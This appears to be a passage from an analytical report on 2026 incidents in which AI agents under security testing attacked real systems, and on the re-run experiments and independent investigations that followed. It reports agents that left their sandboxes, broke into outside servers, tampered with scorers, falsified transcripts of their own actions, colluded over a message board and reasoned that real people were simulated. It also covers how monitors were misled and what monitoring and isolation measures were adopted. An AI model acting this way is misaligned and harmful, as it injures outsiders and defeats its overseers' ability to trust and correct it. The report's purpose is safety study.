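| Mythos 5 | Signs that the server was real | Acting outside the test network | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope just before the next step | Stopping | 0% | 90% |

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, with almost the same name as the fictional one in its task, and kept attacking. In re-runs, further proof that the company was real made no difference, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which the model continued by two-thirds. Nearly all the remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages, and a firmer note from the operator stopped it entirely. The model seems to have assumed that it had permission, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of re-runs.

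The internal research model, which Anthropic has not released, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down. While looking for it, the model reached the real internet. After long deliberation, it concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and then broke into a neighbouring system. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

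The newest model probably stopped by luck in the original run, though that stop made this incident look like the most reassuring of the three and made the model seem the best behaved. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the moment of recognition, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. It never stopped when the company name was invented, so the real name was necessary but usually not enough to make it stop.

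The model might have stopped later anyway. If it had a new 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if the model would have kept ignoring the name in the re-runs where it ignored it at first, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model repeated its mistake about the replica in 75% of Anthropic's replays of the deliberation. When Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous signs of the real internet, it never attacked real targets and always looked for simulated ones instead.

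Anthropic also tried starting the model's next thought for it. With a sentence stating that the target was real, the model stopped every time. A neutral sentence also raised the stopping rate, from 5.5% to 14%, so 14% is the fairer baseline. The increase from 14% to 100% is still very large. It supports part of the July explanation, because the model did stop once its reasoning included the conclusion that the target was real, though it rarely reached that conclusion on its own.

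One edit suggests another cause. Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. In every re-run from the point where its target had disappeared, the model then gave up within four steps. The lack of a way out was therefore probably a but-for cause of the attack. The January incident is consistent with this. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it eventually broke into a stranger's system.

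Hints that the internet was real did not change Mythos 5's behaviour, but an explicit statement did. When Anthropic added a line saying that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of re-runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. Neither simple explanation fits these results well. If Mythos 5 had not cared at all whether its target was real, the line should have had no effect. If it had sincerely wanted to avoid real targets, it should have been more cautious, since it wrote "this may be real" 88% of the time. The line may also have worked partly as an instruction, because it was the kind of thing only an organiser of the exercise would have written.

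Anthropic then let other models take over at the moment of decision in each transcript.

| Model that took over | Declined to proceed in the Mythos 5 transcript | In the research model's transcript | In the Opus 4.7 transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that caused the incident | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | just under 50% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

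Opus 5 would have looked perfectly safe to someone who had seen only the first transcript and hopeless to someone who had seen only the second. Mythos 5.1 did well in all three. The comparison is a little unfair to the models that caused the incidents, because Anthropic picked moments when those models had gone wrong, and a model is most likely to go wrong where it is weakest. The newer models may have other weak points that no incident has exposed yet.

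### Two investigations of the British incident

AISI and Anthropic shared findings while analyzing the attack on the open-source maintainer, and published separate reports on October 23.

Järviniemi and colleagues started from the compaction summary Mythos 5 was using just before it submitted the malicious code. The original summary called the people involved "personas", so the team first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added clarifications, up to 16 in all. Some stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, some that the maintainer was out of scope, and one that the attack would have real consequences. The team ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, with up to 50 turns per run.

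Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. Yet when the team asked it directly with about four clarifications in place, it usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding more clarifications made it say this more often but did not make it attack less often.

The team then added a section at the end of the summary with instructions not to attack and to undo what had already been done. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even at the top of that range, the explicit order had a large effect, whereas 16 statements of fact and scope had none. Placing the order at the end of the summary may have helped, since Mythos 5 quickly stopped following reminders in the PyPI re-runs.

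The first result calls for caution for two reasons. The edited summary still listed the attack among its next steps, so the model's notes contradicted themselves, and it may have treated the plan as more authoritative. The team also counted a run as continuing if the model only prepared for an attack, so 25 out of 25 doesn't mean that Mythos 5 would have sent malicious code every time.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

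Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. It may simply be that a question makes the model think about harm and the task doesn't. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. But thinking about harm may not be enough to make a model stop. In the PyPI transcript, whenever Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled back in 7% of cases, and in 56% it took back what it had conceded and insisted that everything was simulated.

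The AISI team also describes Mythos 5's reasoning as motivated, because its bad arguments always supported the convenient conclusion. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The team listed 15 arguments of this kind, and Mythos 5 used more of them per answer than any other model.

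All 15 arguments in that count support the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, so a model that reaches this conclusion more often will almost automatically score higher. A trend like the one in the PyPI case is better evidence. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The team had Opus 5 judge what the model had learned along the way, and the new information pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and towards a link in just one. Two teams have found the same trend in two incidents, which makes it one of the best-supported findings about Mythos 5.

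Anthropic's report covered all nine runs in which Mythos 5 had left the permitted scope. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic judged the worst run about as serious as the PyPI case, although the model had tried permitted methods first. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 passed the problem off as an "honest mistake" and tried to put the malicious code back. It wrote "I don't think your warning is fair" in a message quoted in Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026).

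XenoSpectrum also reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but that the model almost never stopped once an attack had begun. This is consistent with the effect of the reminders in the PyPI re-runs. Faulty instructions also contributed. In ten of Mythos 5's runs, the prompt mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution, and the model tried that route anyway in seven of them.

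### Replicas and the search for a root cause

In Anthropic's replica of the security challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

Among the older models, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored between 21% and 39%, and Sonnet 5 scored 12%. So in this replica, Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and Anthropic's next models only returned to the level of the models before it.

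Results from replicas outside security work look more like real progress. Anthropic gave the models software and data engineering tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

In every run of the security replica that ended in severe harm, Mythos 5 had written that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of these runs, it treated everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The model apparently concludes easily that a person isn't real when a task requires that conclusion.

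Anthropic then searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. They didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not rewarding them. Mythos 5 had sometimes excused reckless acts in training by saying, correctly, that the website was only a mock-up. Anthropic suspects that this kind of experience makes models too quick to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure.

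The most specific finding concerns training tasks that Anthropic made impossible on purpose, rewarding the model only for accepting that they were. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because staff found it more usable. It now calls that choice a mistake. Comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of leaving the tasks out, because the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which may have discouraged it from checking with anyone.

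In a cleaner, later experiment, Anthropic went back to a point midway through training and continued with a wider set of such tasks. The new version averaged 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the tasks reduce biased reasoning, although there was only one training run of each kind.

But biased reasoning can't fully explain why Mythos 5 stood out. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all had worse average scores on that scale, yet they did severe harm in the security replica far less often. Ability may explain part of the difference. When Opus 4.8 didn't go through with an attack in AISI's scenarios, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone further.

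Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 to hack its rewards, and that version carried out a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. This shows that reward hacking can lead to such behavior, but not that it caused Mythos 5's. There may be no single root cause, since the re-runs turned up so many but-for causes.

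### Better training or better at spotting a test?

Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios. Anthropic thinks better training probably contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the scenarios as tests of their conduct (evaluation awareness).

Believing that the surroundings are simulated tends to have the opposite effect from believing that somebody is grading. A model that thinks its victims are fake may attack more freely than it would in real life, while one that thinks its conduct is being graded may behave better. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than any model except Mythos 5, and it wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up.

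AISI found that the models' awareness of being tested rose as their attacks fell. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, much less often than the newer Anthropic models. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified a test of conduct in 45% of answers, again less often than the newer models. After reading transcripts from the re-runs, the team thought that awareness might partly explain Opus 5.5's good record.

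Anthropic's training experiment supports its explanation, as does the fall in biased reasoning during the training of Opus 5, from an average of 4.4 early on to 1.7 at the end. The newer models' stated reasons also support it. When they held back in AISI's scenarios, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But all this evidence comes from tests too, and a model that had spotted the test would probably give the same good reasons. Both explanations could be true. Training on tasks that are impossible by design might improve a model's behaviour and also teach it to recognise such tasks, so it would behave well in the next test for both reasons.

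The existing results leave half of the necessary comparison empty.

| | Rarely suspects a test of its conduct | Often suspects one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% attacked | unknown |
| Mythos 5.1 | unknown | 0.3% attacked |

If training made the difference, Mythos 5 should still attack in about 60% of runs when it suspects a test, and Mythos 5.1 should hardly ever attack even when it doesn't suspect one. If awareness made the difference, the two models should attack at similar rates when they are equally suspicious, and both rates should change with suspicion.

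The top right cell is easier to fill. An investigator could add clear hints to Mythos 5's scenarios that somebody is judging its conduct, and see whether the attacks stop. To fill the bottom left cell, the investigator has to make Mythos 5.1 less suspicious, either by making the scenarios more realistic or by deleting any mention of a test from its reasoning and letting it continue from the edited text. Deletion may not be enough, because a model can act on a suspicion it never writes down.

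AISI's existing runs could help show how much of the improvement came from the model suspecting a test. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only one of 300 runs. Suppose it mentioned no suspicion in a fifth of them, or 60 runs. If it had behaved like Mythos 5 in those 60, it would have made about 36 attempts. So unless Mythos 5.1 wrote that it suspected a test in nearly every run, its written suspicions can't explain most of the improvement, though suspicions it didn't write down still could.

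The most direct evidence would come from ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect that it is in a simulation. OpenAI found signs of that suspicion in only 0.76% of the model's internal traffic at the company, a figure that Järviniemi and colleagues cite. But ordinary work seldom gives a model a reason to attack anyone, so even a very large number of clean transcripts might contain few situations like the one Mythos 5 faced in July.

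## What outside investigators found in the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic and AISI each investigated incidents that began in their own tests. OpenAI did the same after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it also let three outside researchers study the agents' records. The researchers concluded that the usual explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test, was mostly wrong.

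The test was ExploitGym, in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of them had impossible tasks because the flaw could not lead to the flag. On July 8, one of these agents noticed that it could leave messages for the others in an internal service that supplied software, and it asked for help. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board.

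On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

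### What one investigator had wrong

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three researchers, later listed five things she had been very wrong about at the start. She had held a definite view on three of them.

| | What Cotra first assumed | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents, or one agent with several helpers | About 1,200 separate agents |
| Messages | Perhaps an agent's summaries for itself, or stray files that others happened to see | Several message boards in active use |
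| Goal | Stealing the answers | Mostly learning how the scorer worked |

She had not expected the other two findings. Agents risked failing their own tasks to help other agents, and they worked hard to falsify the records of what they had done.

Her initial assumptions were reasonable given what was public. In July The Decoder also reported that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. Anyone who could see the message board could correct the first two assumptions by counting, but correcting the third was harder because it required judging why the agents acted.

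### Why the agents attacked

The order of events is the best evidence for the later explanation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which let them calculate the flag for any task. One agent retrieved a real flag and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. The first break-in at Hugging Face came about two days later. If the agents' only goal had been to get the answers, they could have submitted the calculated flags and finished before then.

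The agents held back from submitting a calculated flag because they expected a second check. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had got the flag any other way. They described an agent that had already seen its calculated flag as "poisoned". OpenAI ran no such check, and any of them could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

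From the evening of July 9 until the attack, most activity on the board was aimed at fooling this imaginary scorer. Agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the scoring and falsify their transcripts. Some agents with little budget left ended their runs early so the others could learn what the scorer did. This work led to the search for material on Hugging Face.

The agents' written reasoning gives less clear support. The team had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and tag every motive it found.

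| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two motives, so we can't use these counts to choose between the two explanations. The AI also picked a main motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30. But the investigators had no time to check these choices carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If a quarter of the 60 belonged in the other group, the two groups would be the same size.

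One of the leading attackers, the agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, wrote that it might find earlier agents' hidden logs for its exact task, and that even failed attempts could contain new ideas. It added that it had a large budget and could help the others. This reasoning is closer to looking for solutions than to studying the scorer, but it doesn't fully fit either explanation.

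METR also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One wrote that the attack was out of scope but that its task was impossible, and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." After one agent showed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The attack may have begun because agents were curious about the scorer, but much of its spread came from agents following the example of others.

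The investigators can therefore be confident that the agents did not need to steal the flags. The agents' main motive was probably to learn about the scorer, though this is less certain. The investigators wrote in their report that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by that aim. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, called it "the main reason" without the hedge.

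### How the remedies differ

Someone acting on the first explanation would protect the answers, for example by moving solutions off Hugging Face or restricting access to private datasets. These measures would not have stopped agents that could already calculate every flag.

The later explanation suggests removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report a task as impossible without penalty. When Anthropic offered its research model a similar way out in re-runs, the model always gave up. The explanation also suggests keeping the scorer and the official transcripts where agents can't reach them. Some agents that expect their transcripts to be checked may falsify them instead of following the rules.

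OpenAI could also have told the agents, truthfully, that nobody would check how they had obtained their flags. That might well have prevented the attack, because the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated. But they would still have been cheating, and OpenAI would have recorded many false successes and overestimated how well its models could hack.

There is good evidence that difficult tasks mattered. OpenAI identified 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks for which no model had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task outside the group.

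However, agents also tend to work longer on harder tasks, which gives them more time to find a message board. OpenAI found that participation could rise with both task difficulty and the amount of reasoning. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to vary how much reasoning agents can do on the same tasks.

It is also unclear how many of the tasks were impossible. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into with the intended flaw. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that models had answered 78% of the tasks correctly at least once, though some of those correct answers may have come from cheating.

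### The investigation as a measuring instrument

Cotra, Greenblatt and Hjalmar Wijk of METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, and the data improved a great deal afterward.

The team began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the team picked random messages from the board and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found only three of the agents that had written 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and could trace only a quarter of them.

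On the third visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts of nearly all the agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time the team could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent, and it found the exact action behind 93 of them. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. Few incident reports include such a direct test of completeness.

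The team discovered the falsified transcripts only on this third visit. An earlier scan for deception had missed them, and the team had already sent OpenAI four versions of its report. If the investigation had ended after the first two days, it would probably not have revealed the falsified transcripts to the public.

The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves. One person would have needed about 50 hours to read a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and most transcripts were longer than that. Even at that length, reading all of them would have taken one person more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

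These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board.

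The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them but could not rule it out. They thought its summaries might make the attackers look more honest and better coordinated than they were. So readers should be more sceptical of the reassuring findings about deception and of the most impressive stories about teamwork.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases that the team found were small and obvious tests. In one, the agent appeared to run a command to print the word "REAL", but the transcript shows the output as "SPOOFTEST".

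The 7% figure is a lower limit because more skilful forgeries would be harder to find. The investigators argue that if some agents had hidden their actions completely, there should also be partly successful attempts, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but it depends on a search that had already missed at least one known case.

### Which findings hold up

| Finding | How well supported | Reason |
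|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Well supported | The messages survive, and nearly all can be matched to an agent |
| Agents could calculate the flags before the attack | Well supported | The messages can be dated, and an agent confirmed the method on a real flag |
| Agents often knew the attack was outside their task | Well supported | Several wrote so plainly, and the team found none that concluded the opposite |
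| Learning about the scorer was the main motive | Tentative | The timing fits, but an AI sorted the motives and nobody checked it carefully |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Tentative | The search relied on a model that tended to excuse them |
| No agent rewrote its earlier record | Tentative | A successful attempt might have left no trace |
| How training led to the behaviour | Out of scope | |
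| Whether the agents would have done something worse | Out of scope | |
| Whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate | Out of scope | |

That 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack is weak evidence of how often agents in general would do so, because the 1,200 had already found a place for cheating and stayed. If "tens of thousands" means that OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, then at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. The agents also influenced one another, so their 700 decisions to join were far from independent.

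Cotra's observation that the agents were altruistic is well supported as a description of their behaviour. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run after others urged it to "sacrifice" itself. But this agent already considered itself poisoned, and wrote that its prospects might be close to zero. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, so the behaviour may be an ordinary result of that training. The investigators weren't allowed to pursue this possibility.

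The agents observed some limits. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another, which had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them did, and some wrote that they had nobody to tell.

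### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its report on August 26, the same day as the investigators. It covers a longer period and more questions, and it repeats the first explanation of the agents' motive, that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online." The report includes some evidence for this, since agents downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a similar test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. But those files could also have interested an agent that wanted to know how such tests are scored. The investigators' account is better because OpenAI doesn't explain why agents that could calculate their flags would need to steal solutions.

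The two reports also seem to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR says the tampering altered the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and presumes a grader would have used the same ones. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate set of logs, but neither report settles whether it does. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

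OpenAI's account is most useful on training, which the outsiders couldn't examine. OpenAI found that agents had begun leaving each other messages in the same internal service during training in May. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI also found that probing of forbidden systems and serious unauthorised communication both increased during one of the research model's training runs.

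This makes training a likely contributor. It doesn't show which rewards were responsible, because a model also becomes more capable during training and may attempt more for that reason. OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept the company's claim that the incident was an outlier. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may be rare across all uses of AI, but it was not rare in this test. Agents took control of the same internal service in late June and overloaded it on July 4. On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face was over, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to break into OpenAI's systems again.

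OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its searches for this kind of behaviour with hindsight, so catching this incident is a weak test of whether the monitoring would catch the next one. As Forlini points out, OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, and METR describes only part of it, so outsiders can't test how much the wording mattered.

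### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR received free computing but no other payment. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

Several critics argued that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI could have ended the arrangement at any time and METR's access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill. They said OpenAI also got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny of a real one. These critics mostly praised the investigators and objected to the terms they worked under. One wanted companies to give a neutral body the kind of access that the NTSB has after an air accident, and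 suggested a law to require it if they refuse.

Another critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly. The official period began on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The team obtained only one earlier transcript, in which an agent discovers a message board that was already in use. The team therefore never saw how the agents first learned to cooperate, which may matter more than anything the agents did in July.

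METR acknowledges that it knew its findings could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. It also argues that voluntary sharing is valuable and that OpenAI set a good precedent.

The critics are right to object to the word "independent", since an airline can't decide which hours of a flight the NTSB may examine. But if the investigators had withdrawn, the public would probably have learned much less. OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data when the team pointed out gaps, and the team discovered the falsified transcripts through that extra access. The terms limited which questions the investigators could answer, but they seem to have distorted the answers much less. A company with more to hide could offer the same terms and then not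 invite the investigators back.

### What finding the root cause would take

In July, before this investigation began, METR described what a full investigation needs. The Decoder lists the access METR asked for, which goes well beyond what OpenAI provided.

| Access that METR wants | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for July 7 to 13 |
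| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Retraining without parts of the training data (for the most thorough investigations) | None |

METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months. Searching the training data would show how often agents had cheated or cooperated without permission before July, and how often they were rewarded for it. Retraining would test whether those rewards made a difference. If a model trained without the collaboration exercises still built message boards, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's explanation for the behaviour. A first test could use a smaller model or repeat only a late stage of training to limit the cost.

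Anthropic has also been giving METR transcripts from its own incidents, but METR does not appear to have published an investigation of them yet.

Testing the agents' motive would take far fewer resources. An investigator could restart agents from just before they joined the attack and tell some of them that nobody will check how they got their flags. If most of those agents then submitted the calculated flag and left Hugging Face alone, that would show they would not have joined the attack without their fear of the scorer. If they attacked anyway, the investigators' explanation would need revising. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted, and even its own researchers can't use it.

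## Acting when the cause is uncertain

Nobody may ever establish exactly why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI still has to decide how to run its next security test. Levine describes the same problem in politics in *explaining a past election versus deciding what to do next*. Levine thinks there is no way to test whether a single factor decided the 2024 election. But Kamala Harris's team had to act in September of that year, and they needed some account of the race to do so. An AI developer can test parts of its explanation of an incident, but it often has to act before it has the results.

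### Choosing between two remedies

In an invented example, a software company asks an agent to clear out old files, and the agent deletes a customer's database. The engineers have three possible explanations: a vague prompt (40% likely), training that taught the agent to force its way through obstacles (35%), or a faulty tool that labelled the database as old (25%).

They can put only one remedy in place. Rewriting the prompt would remove 90% of the risk if the prompt caused the problem, and none otherwise. Requiring a staff member to approve every deletion would remove 50% of the risk whichever of the three possible causes is the real one, because busy staff would catch about half of the bad requests.

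| | Vague prompt (40%) | Training (35%) | Faulty tool (25%) | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt | 90% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Require approval | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Approval is the better choice, even though the vague prompt is the most likely explanation. Rewriting the prompt would be better only if the engineers were more than 56% sure that the prompt was the cause.

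The engineers could run an easy test that might reverse their choice, re-running the agent from just before the deletion with a clearer prompt. If the test always identified the cause correctly, they would rewrite the prompt in the 40% of cases where it was the cause and require approval in the rest. Their expected reduction would rise from 50% to 66%.

If the test were right only 80% of the time, a result indicating that the prompt was the cause would make that explanation 73% likely, and rewriting the prompt would be the better choice. The expected reduction with this test would be 57%. A test that was right 60% of the time would be useless, because even a result indicating the prompt would leave that explanation only 50% likely, and the engineers would require approval whatever the test showed.

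If they could use both remedies, and approval caught half of the deletions that the new prompt didn't prevent, the expected reduction would be 68%, slightly better than with a perfect test followed by one remedy. Developers should therefore be wary of spending weeks on a diagnosis when they could use both remedies.

The percentages are guesses, and the true cause may not be on the list. This is another reason to prefer requiring approval, which would probably help even then because it blocks the deletion whatever the cause.

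### What would have helped in the summer of 2026

The incidents of that summer involved different failures, as Ciaran Martin told Scientific American. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment, Anthropic and Meta had left tests connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI had left its tests connected on purpose. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating the cases as the same failure will lead companies to the wrong remedy. For example, checking that the internet was switched off would have protected Anthropic but not AISI, which already knew that it was on.

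In Martin's view, the incidents shared a lack of monitoring. Someone watching live could have stopped the agents without knowing why they were attacking. AISI plans to monitor future tests as they run. It believes this would have revealed the behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the measures the company took in August, while it was still studying the cause. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would work under two explanations.

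| Measure | If the model honestly thought everything was simulated | If it was reckless or its reasoning was biased |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the internet and checking this before each test | Helps | Helps |
| A live monitor that blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person | Helps | Helps |
| Checking that the task can be solved | Helps | Helps |
| Telling the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none | Helps | Helps a little |
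| Fixing training tasks that reward cheating | Little effect | Helps |

The small wording change in the fourth row is sensible because an instruction to stay off the internet remains valid even if someone has left the connection open. Falsely telling the model there is no internet gives it a reason to doubt what it sees. But in re-runs Mythos 5 soon stopped following reminders of its limits, so developers shouldn't rely on wording alone.

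In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic recommended checking the connection and monitoring tests live. These are still good measures, although Anthropic has since withdrawn the explanation it gave with them. A company that had accepted that explanation and done nothing more would have missed the problems in training.

How well monitoring works also depends partly on the cause. Anthropic tried several safeguards on the records of its incidents, including auto mode, a feature of its programming tool that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that model's attack looked like a normal security exercise.

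In the PyPI case, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was shown the reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But the same monitor caught the research model's attack mainly because the model had written about the harm it was doing, and would probably have missed it from the actions alone. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would be safer than always removing it.

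A similar rule can help with test results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Evaluators can then take the result seriously without first working out what the model believed.

A test isolated from the internet is less realistic and may miss dangerous abilities. AISI had deliberately accepted the risk of open internet access, but Anthropic reports that such access is no longer standard in AISI's security tests.

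Isolation may also stop working as agents improve. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra calls focusing only on securing the test environment a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look hard for holes if they are still trying to beat the scorer. Anthropic accepts that isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but says isolation can't be the only safeguard: "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

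AISI (2026) starts with the test environment, arguing that it must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The two positions are compatible. Developers can isolate tests now, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that always behaves well, so isolation should come first. But a developer that only isolates its tests is relying on every future model being unable to escape the test environment.

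### When training fits the test

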